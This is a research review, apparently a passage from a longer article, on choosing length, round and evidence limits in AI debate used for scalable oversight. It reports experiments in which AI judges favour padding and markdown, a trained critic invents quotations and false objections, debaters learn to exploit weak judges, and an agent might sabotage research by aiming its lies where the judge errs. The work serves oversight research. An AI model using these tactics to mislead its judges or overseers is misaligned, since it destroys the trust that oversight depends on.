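| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

If a judge never called a tie, a score of +0.44 would mean it preferred the longer answer 72% of the time. With 50 pairs, Claude's score amounts to a difference of only six pairs and GPT-4o's to two, so the evidence that either model prefers short answers is weak. The difference between these two models and the other three is much larger. All five are older than current models, and they compared answers, not debates. A researcher would have to test a new judge to know whether it has the bias.

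Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off. All five models preferred the complete answer, at rates from 88% to 100%. Even judges that favor padding can therefore detect an omission in a shorter text, at least when it is as obvious as a missing ending.

Formatting affected most of these judges more than length did. Soumik gave them pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human readers preferred it only 57% of the time on average in a sample of 30 pairs, so the models weren't just responding to better readability. A debater that cannot write more than its opponent could still sway such a judge with bullet points.

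### Quotations without arguments

In one version of an experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters could show the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, verified quotations from the story but write no arguments of their own, which amounts to a speech limit of zero. In another, they could argue but had no verified quotations. In the standard version, they could do both.

The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest side, so for these questions, a strict limit on the debaters' own words and a generous limit on quotations would have favored the honest side. Khan and colleagues still allowed arguments in their main experiment because human judges find debates with arguments more natural to read.

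The result probably depends on the type of question. The researchers had chosen questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the stories contained clear evidence for the right answer. Even so, when human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the researchers attributed 26% of the errors to an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations and 14% to one that required a large inference from the text (an error could have several causes). In a debate about whether a computer program works, quoting the program without explaining it would probably help the judge much less.

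Human judges' errors also suggest that debaters often used their space badly. The most common cause, in 67% of the errors, was that the honest debater chose poor evidence. The story often contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the debater left it out or repeated one from an earlier round. A higher evidence limit would not help a debater that has room for the decisive quotation but does not choose it.

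### Longer speeches and human judges

Khan and colleagues also tested two argument lengths with human judges, 80 to 110 words and 300 to 350 words, in a preliminary experiment with 32 questions and 578 judgments. Across all the preliminary and main experiments with GPT-4 debaters, people who read finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time. Tripling the length therefore probably changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points in either direction.

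Before this experiment, when they had not yet enforced any word limit, Khan and colleagues asked their judges about length. Of the 16 who replied, 56% said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference. The judges did not necessarily judge longer arguments better, because a fuller explanation can also make a wrong answer easier to follow.

In both versions of that experiment, the two sides wrote about the same amount. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when only one side writes more. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one AI accuse the real culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. For each story, they made a normal debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias in human judgment. This gave them 68 debates in all. The techniques were:

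- verbosity, or writing at greater length
- anchoring, or getting the reader to fix on information presented early
- logical fallacies, such as presenting only two options when there are more
- jargon, or technical and professional-sounding language

Each technique appeared equally often on the side accusing the culprit and on the side accusing the innocent suspect. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged. They recruited participants online and paid them a small bonus for naming the real culprit. Each of the 369 participants in the final analysis read one debate and had to spend a minimum time on each speech.

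| Technique | Shift toward the side using it, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four combined | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

With a shift of 11.1 points, a side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 61% if it lengthened its speeches. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect of the four techniques, but its interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish an effect of length alone. The interval is so wide because the researchers planned for only 80 people to read a debate with a lengthened side. The combined effect of the four techniques is statistically significant, and the researchers found no evidence that the techniques differed in strength.

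The researchers made a side more verbose by giving it an additional supporting reason, so readers may have responded to that reason and not to the extra words. Like the studies of human persuasion, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

The way the researchers selected the debates may have inflated the effect. Six AI models judged every altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved toward the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they regenerated it. A debater that simply writes more may therefore gain less than 11 points. But training against AI judges would select arguments in a similar way, so these debates may resemble what a trained debater would write.

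Since Liu and colleagues applied the techniques to both sides, the shift favors whoever uses them, whether or not that side is right. An honest debater could use extra length too. But winning could come to depend more on style and less on the truth, which would make verdicts a poorer training signal.

Few participants recognized what had influenced them. When asked after their verdict, 30% correctly said which side had used a biasing technique and 11% identified the technique. Those who correctly identified the side that used it had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. These figures don't prove that noticing a technique protects a judge from it, because people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

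### Adding more rounds

More rounds give the honest side more chances to expose false claims and the dishonest side more chances to make them. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, extra rounds didn't make any AI judge more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, while weaker judges got worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly after the second round.

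Khan and colleagues suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate how convincing each draft argument was, the dishonest side's arguments scored lower in later rounds and the honest side's scored higher. Both results may hold if only a strong judge can follow the exchange well enough to benefit from it. This explanation would also fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that judges did better with two independent arguments than with a debate of the same length.

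The researchers used three rounds anyway, so that a debater could present a case, criticize the opponent's and then defend its own. They also knew that the human judges in Michael and colleagues' study sometimes ended debates too early. Of the judges they surveyed, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first round.

Elasky and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on later rounds. In their debates, a model called the proposer answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees with the answer and why. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the answer is correct. The researchers also asked the judge for verdicts based on the answer alone and on the answer plus the critic's opening statement. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts at each stage.

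| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | With the critic's opening | With all later speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 21.7% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 16.7% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
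| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (programming) | 25.1% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

In the first three rows, the critic's opening cut errors by nearly half or more, and the later speeches changed almost nothing. In the last two rows, neither made much difference. A full debate used about twice as much text as one that ended after the critic's opening, counting everything the models read and wrote.

Error rates can stay similar even when many verdicts change, because corrections and new mistakes can cancel out. Elasky and colleagues therefore compared the judge's verdicts with and without the later speeches on every question. In the next table, "same verdict" is the share of questions on which the two verdicts matched, whether or not they were correct. The next two columns count the verdicts that changed in each direction. The last two are derived from the change in the error rate, since every changed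 verdict either corrects a mistake or makes a new one.

| Judge | Same verdict | From accepting the answer to rejecting it | From rejecting to accepting | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 94.1% | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 96.3% | 14 | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.6% | 39 | 24 | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 28 | 104 | 67 | 65 |

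Across all five judges, the later speeches changed 239 of 3,185 verdicts. They corrected 123 mistakes and introduced 116, so they favored neither truth nor falsehood. They did favor the proposer when the judge was Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the five. It switched to accepting the answer almost four times as often as it switched to rejecting it, but became no more accurate.

Some of the new mistakes came from the judge itself. Elasky and colleagues looked at cases in which the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had correctly accepted an answer after the critic's opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though both debaters had agreed that it was right. The judge tended to invent its own counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake. Its instructions to be skeptical and check the answer independently may have encouraged this.

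Extra speeches had a clearer effect when there was no opponent. Elasky and colleagues also compared verdicts on the answer alone with verdicts after the proposer had defended it in two speeches. In the puzzle experiments, the speeches helped the judge recognize correct answers but also led it to accept more wrong ones:

| Judge | Correct answer rejected, before and after the speeches | Wrong answer accepted, before and after the speeches |
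|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8% → 0.8% | 13.3% → 18.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 21.0% → 2.5% | 16.0% → 27.7% |

These are shares of all the puzzles. Longer one-sided arguments therefore helped whoever was making them, whether their answer was right or wrong. Total errors still fell because most of the proposers' answers were correct. If most had been wrong, the same arguments would probably have increased errors.

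None of these experiments tested debates like the halving method, where more rounds should in theory help. Khan and colleagues note that their judges read the whole debate and weighed it up, as did Elasky and colleagues' judges. In that format, debaters can give their best points at the start, and later rounds mostly repeat or defend them. But a long calculation that debaters have to divide twenty times could still need twenty rounds.

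### Speaking first or last

The order of speeches can also favor one side, and its effect depends partly on the number of rounds. In a sequential debate, the second debater replies to the speech the first has just given. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the speeches from earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues tested both formats in 2025, with about 200 words per turn and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and found that the sequential format significantly favored the second debater.

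They attribute this to the second debater's extra chance to attack and to its having the last word. The second debater can reply to every speech its opponent makes. The first can reply to none of its opponent's speeches in a one-round debate, two of three in a three-round debate, and nine of ten in a ten-round debate. A tight round limit should therefore make the imbalance worse, although the last word goes unanswered at any length.

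The questions in that study had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the advantage helps the honest side. In general, it should help whichever side speaks second. Researchers can avoid the imbalance with simultaneous speeches, as Carro and colleagues (2026) and Khan and colleagues (2024) did. Simultaneous speeches also let researchers show the judge each debate twice, with the speeches swapped, which is useful because some AI judges prefer whatever they read in a particular position. If the debaters had replied to each other within a round, swapping their speeches would make the debate incoherent.

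People may favor the first speaker instead. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment named the real culprit 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused that culprit, spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about six debates in ten, whether it was right or wrong. But the experiment used only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve, which could explain the difference.

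### What happens when debaters train to win

In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the debaters but didn't train them. Training rewards a debater for anything that makes the judge choose it, so even a judge's slight preference for long speeches could have a large effect after thousands of debates. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic in 2026, for example, its speeches grew much longer until they gave it a word limit.

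Carro and colleagues describe Kenton and colleagues' study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a system gets higher rewards without doing its task better. An opponent can therefore help protect a weak judge from misleading solutions, but it may also learn to exploit the judge if its speeches have no length limit.

Debaters can still exploit a judge under a word limit. Carro and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weaker model as the judge, the models became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge. In an argument of any length, a debater could exploit the preference for markdown that Soumik found, or a judge's willingness to believe quotations that the software has marked as unverified. Khan and colleagues had to rewrite their judge's instructions to stop it from giving these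 quotations as much weight as verified ones.

Khan and colleagues' method of choosing the most persuasive draft gives some idea of what training under a word limit might do, because it also rewards persuasion, though it leaves the model unchanged. They compared 20 debaters made from four models. The debaters chose between different numbers of drafts or revised their arguments after criticism, and all had to write between 70 and 150 words. As debaters became more persuasive overall, they improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones, and the judge became more accurate. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

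That result supports debate under a word limit, but it doesn't show that the limit was responsible, because the researchers didn't repeat the tournament without one. Picking the best of 16 or 32 drafts is also a weaker method than training, because the model can use only the tricks that happen to appear in those drafts and can't develop one over many debates. Khan and colleagues add that their debaters had already learned from human ratings to be fairly honest, and often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. A model trained only to win might not be honest or concede.

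Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. This might work for length because, judging by the verbosity scores, a debater that padded its speeches to exploit Llama's bias would gain nothing with Claude. But Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel with three to seven AI judges, and none significantly improved accuracy. With human judges and a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterward.

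Elasky and colleagues warn that rebuttals may matter more in training than in their experiment, which measured only verdicts on finished debates. Practice at rebuttal might produce better debaters even if rebuttals rarely change a verdict. Opening statements could also become more honest, because a critic that expects the proposer to answer has less reason to invent a flaw. To test this, researchers would have to train one group of debaters with rebuttals and another without, then compare their opening statements.

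## Setting length limits in debate-based oversight

Anyone who sets up a debate has to choose the four limits before knowing which side is right. The experiments don't point to a single best length, and a limit that protects the judge from one tactic can leave the honest side unable to answer another.

### What each limit prevents and what it costs

| Limit | What a tighter limit prevents | What the honest side loses | Where the loss is greatest |
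|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Padding, and long uninterrupted attempts to mislead | Qualifications and intermediate steps | Subtle errors that take several steps to explain |
| Round | A weak judge losing track of the exchange | Replies to misleading points | Long calculations that debaters have to split many times |
| Evidence | A flood of selected facts | Facts that its case needs | Claims that are true only if every condition holds |
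| Reading | Skimming and fatigue | The context of the disputed step | Questions where many weak facts add up |

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that short statements make a judge harder to manipulate. Their suggestion concerns how much a debater can say before the opponent replies. Three statements of 100 words contain as much text as one of 300, but they give the opponent two chances to warn the judge before the speaker finishes. These chances help only if the manipulation takes more than one statement and the opponent can expose it within the same limit.

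A word limit doesn't stop manipulation that takes very few words, but a reply can. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. Giving the solver one rebuttal kept the weak judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and the solver became almost as accurate as it did with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary tests with the normal judge found no benefit from the rebuttal. A weak judge may therefore need one more round than a strong one, although Khan and colleagues found that several extra rounds made weak judges worse.

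The exact speech limit may matter less than having one. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words in separate training runs, which reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but the solver stayed accurate. They ran each limit only once, and only on competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers still consider the limits a drawback because they can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough to help the judge.

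The case for a reading limit is that judges overlook things. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of the wrong verdicts after debates and 11% after consultancies. People can also save time without shortening the debates. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, with a person also judging some of them as a check. But a model that predicts human verdicts well will also reproduce any human preference for long speeches.

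### Equal and unequal allowances

Giving both sides the same word limit keeps either from winning just by writing more, but it doesn't give them the same chance to make their case. Suppose a contract has 12 conditions, and documenting whether each was met takes 25 words. The debater arguing for compliance must document all 12, which takes 300 words, while the debater arguing for breach needs to document only one violation, which takes 25. If each gets 150 words, only the debater arguing for breach can finish.

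Kenton and colleagues limit the critic's length but not the solution's. This suits mathematics, where the solution has to contain a whole derivation while the critic only has to identify one mistake. In a separate test without a critic, the researchers made the solver write numbered steps and limited the number of characters in each. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without these rules and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting left the solver less capacity for the mathematics.

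Giving extra words to the side with the burden of proof requires deciding which side that is. In court, the burden usually falls on whoever brings the claim, but that side doesn't always have the longer case to make. In the contract debate, one debater accuses the supplier of a breach, but the debater who denies it needs twelve facts, so a rule that gave the accuser extra words would help the side that needs fewer.

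The designer could instead base the limits on the form of the question, giving more room to a claim that everything on a list is true than to a claim that something on it is false. Many questions, such as whether to hire someone, don't have such a clear form. Debaters could also request the length they need, but both would ask for the maximum unless extra words carried a penalty. A penalty would again put the side with the longer case at a disadvantage.

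Another option is to give both sides the longer allowance. A debater trained to win would probably fill the space even if its case is short, especially if the judge likes long speeches. Unequal allowances have a similar risk, because the extra words meant for a longer proof may also sway the judge by their number. Researchers could measure this effect with the design Liu and colleagues used for verbosity, giving the extra room to each side in turn.

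### Penalties for padding and separate room for quotations

Kenton and colleagues enforced their limits with a penalty proportional to the number of words over the limit, so a critic could finish an important sentence for a small penalty. A penalty on every word would be harder on long honest cases. At 0.1 points per 100 words, the 300-word defense of compliance would lose 0.3 points and the 25-word accusation only 0.025.

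A penalty for padding alone would be fairer, but someone has to recognize the padding. Kovařík and Carey note that software can enforce a ban on repeating the same words, but a ban on rephrasing earlier points requires a judge. Judges may also penalize useful repetition, such as restating an early definition to show that it conflicts with a later claim.

The designer can also look for a judge that padding doesn't sway. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested AI judges by adding a fixed piece of harmless filler to answers. The bias score was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. The designer could test debate judges in a similar way, by adding filler to one side's speeches and counting how many verdicts change.

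With a separate allowance for quotations, debaters don't have to choose between documenting a point and explaining it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, quotations counted toward the character limit for each turn. A designer might instead allow 150 words of argument plus 100 words of quotation, with software to verify the quotations. Such software would have exposed the quotations that the critic invented in the study by Kenton and colleagues. The extra room helps most when the answer is in a text, and less when both sides accept the text but disagree about what follows from it.

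Rules about unanswered points also affect how much debaters need to write. The AI debaters in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) were told that a dropped argument counted as conceded. Under a tight speech limit, this rule favors the side that makes more claims, as in tournament debating. The one-flaw rule avoids this, but it requires debaters to commit to specific claims, for example through the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues developed.

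### Scoring that rewards a concession

In a zero-sum debate, a debater that admits defeat gets the lowest possible score, so it has no reason to stop arguing. Irving and colleagues expected debaters to resign once they had no useful reply, but Kenton and colleagues' critic rarely conceded by the end of training, because its reward depended on persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. Early in training, it had often confirmed correct solutions, as its prompt instructed.

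A designer could reward the critic for conceding. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for winning, 0 for losing and 0.3 for conceding before the judge decides. It will then concede whenever its chance of winning is below 30%. If false objections persuade the judge 20% of the time and true ones 70% of the time, the critic scores best by conceding when the solution is right and arguing when it's wrong.

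This works only if true objections are clearly more persuasive than false ones, and that can depend on the speech limit. Suppose false objections succeed 40% of the time, while a true but subtle objection limited to 50 words succeeds 35% of the time. Any payment large enough to discourage the false objections would also discourage the true one. If a 150-word limit raised the true objection's success rate to 60% without helping the false ones, a payment of 0.5 would discourage only the false ones.

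If the solver still gets its full point, the 0.3 points awarded for each concession raise the total, and two systems that train together could learn to concede wrongly. Taking those points from the solver keeps the total at 1 but penalizes a solver whose answer was right.

In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, which is discouraging. However, a draw differs from a rewarded concession. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the choice between disputing and conceding by having one side state probabilities.

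### Swapping the speaking order

Kovařík and Carey prove that in feature debate, when both sides play optimally, a debater does at least as well going second as going first. Moving the debater who wants a high estimate from first to second therefore never lowers the judge's final estimate. Running the debate in both orders shows how much the estimate changes.

Suppose the judge gives a claim a 30% probability when the debaters speak in one order and 80% when they speak in the other. Whatever the true answer is, at least one of these estimates must be off by 25 points or more. If a longer debate narrows the gap, the shorter limit favored whoever spoke last.

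A debate can reach the same wrong result in both speaking orders. In the earlier example of a claim that needed ten facts, the dishonest side won under a limit of six, whoever spoke first. Swapping the order reveals an advantage for the last speaker, but not one for the side whose case takes fewer facts.

If the last speaker has an advantage, the designer can restrict the final speech. Liu and colleagues allowed debaters to reinterpret earlier evidence in their rebuttals but not to introduce new evidence. This prevents a debater from presenting a misleading fact when nobody can answer it, but it also prevents an honest debater from using a new document to answer a misleading fact from the previous speech. A compromise would be to allow new evidence only as a direct reply to the other side's last point, but the judge would have to enforce this.

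### Checking whether the judge's view settles

The designer can also record the judge's confidence in one answer after every round. If it goes from 60% to 72%, 76% and 77%, another round probably won't change the verdict. If it goes from 60% to 25%, 80% and 35%, the winner depends on the round limit.

A judge who has to state a view after every round may become reluctant to change it. Giving each partial transcript to a different person avoids this, and an AI judge can read each one without any memory of its earlier views. But debaters who expect three more rounds may save their best points for later, so cutting a transcript short isn't the same as running a shorter debate.

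Judges can be wrong even after they settle on a view. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people judged debates and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were right 61.3% of the time, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just 27.6% of the judgments met it. Confidence helped identify which debates needed a second look, but about a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong.

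### A pilot at several lengths

A designer can check this most directly by rerunning debates on questions with known answers under several limits, telling the debaters the limit each time. Suppose the designer runs, under each of three sets of rules, 200 debates about contracts the supplier fulfilled and 200 about contracts it breached. These invented figures show how often the honest debater wins.

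| | 100 words per speech | 300 words per speech | 100 words, and the accuser must name the failed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier complied | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| Supplier breached | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| Average | 71% | 72% | 81% |

The longer limit gives the honest side room to document compliance and a dishonest defender room to distract the judge from a breach, but neither effect is visible in the average. With 200 debates in each group, the 16-point rise has a margin of error of about 9 points and the 14-point fall a margin of about 8, so neither is likely to be due to chance. With 50 debates in each group, the margins would double, and the designer couldn't be confident that either change was real.

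The designer can't set a 300-word limit for compliant suppliers and a 100-word limit for the others, because in real use nobody knows which suppliers comply. If nine in ten do, the longer limit raises the honest win rate from 60.6% to 73.6%, but it also makes breaches harder to catch, and catching them may be the purpose of the debates. In training, a system could learn to lie wherever lies win most often, so the lowest honest win rate in each column is a safer guide than the average. By that standard, 300 words is better than 100 (70% against 58%), but requiring a specific accusation is better than either and keeps the speeches short.

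Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, showed a similar pattern. Its error rate barely changed with the later speeches, but it accepted a wrong answer in 14.9% of all cases, up from 11.1%, and rejected a right one in 7.5%, down from 11.4%.

Questions with known answers may differ from the ones that people need debate for. In a summary of their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues give the example of whether a coding agent's work is maintainable, which no automatic test can fully settle. The results of a pilot of length limits may also change as the debaters improve, so the pilot would need repeating. Michael and colleagues similarly recommend continuing to check an AI judge against human judgments as debaters get stronger and move to new subjects.

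### Whether several judges correct a shared bias

A majority vote among several judges can make a bad length limit less harmful if their mistakes cancel out, but it makes the problem worse if they all prefer long speeches. Suppose a padded wrong answer persuades each of nine judges 60% of the time. Even if the judges err independently, the majority will choose that answer 73% of the time. If it persuades each judge only 40% of the time, the majority will choose it 27% of the time. Voting therefore helps only when each judge is more likely than not to resist the padding.

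AI judges don't err independently either. Under a standard formula, n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for panels of MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 judges on one benchmark. Nine MiniMax judges would be worth about 1.4 independent ones, and nine Qwen3 judges barely more than one.

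Mixing models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even when researchers tuned them on the correct answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

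Carro and colleagues tested parts of Voudouris and colleagues' proposal to use diverse juries. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. When seven judges came from a mix of five models and each judge had a different persona, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so they can't tell which helped.

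Discussion among judges can also spread mistakes. In panels of three judges running the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. When people discussed the debate, their accuracy barely changed.

These experiments didn't vary length, so they don't directly test how well a jury resists padding. A designer could test this by adding filler to the dishonest side's speeches and comparing the jury's verdicts with those of its least biased member. If that member does better than the jury, the extra judges are making the bias worse.

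### Limits in a safety case

Groups that run debates give more guidance on testing the judge than on choosing a length. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, from 2026, recommends checking, before using debate on a new kind of question, that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and that the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Kenton and colleagues give the most guidance on length. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them, but they would like to replace word limits with a method that gives the critic more room to explain.

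Developers might eventually have to justify their limits in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company would train the agent through debate. The argument depends on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
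2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays honest while it is in use.
4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

A length limit most directly affects whether the second claim holds. If false answers usually win on some class of question under the chosen limit, an agent that gets better at debate will get better at lying about those questions. Separate win rates for each class, like those in the pilot, would be evidence for or against the claim. UK AISI says its argument is "not strong with current techniques."

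Systematic human error remains an open problem. The *Cognitive Science* part of AISI's research agenda lists limited attention and cognitive biases among the causes and calls for evaluation methods that reduce their effect. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes these errors from random ones, which a debate procedure can overcome by asking people more often.

The same distinction matters for the fourth claim. If a short limit makes verdicts a little more random on every question, a research project may be able to tolerate the errors, because other work will probably expose them. If the limit instead lets false answers win on one recognizable class of question, an agent trying to sabotage the research could concentrate its lies on those questions.
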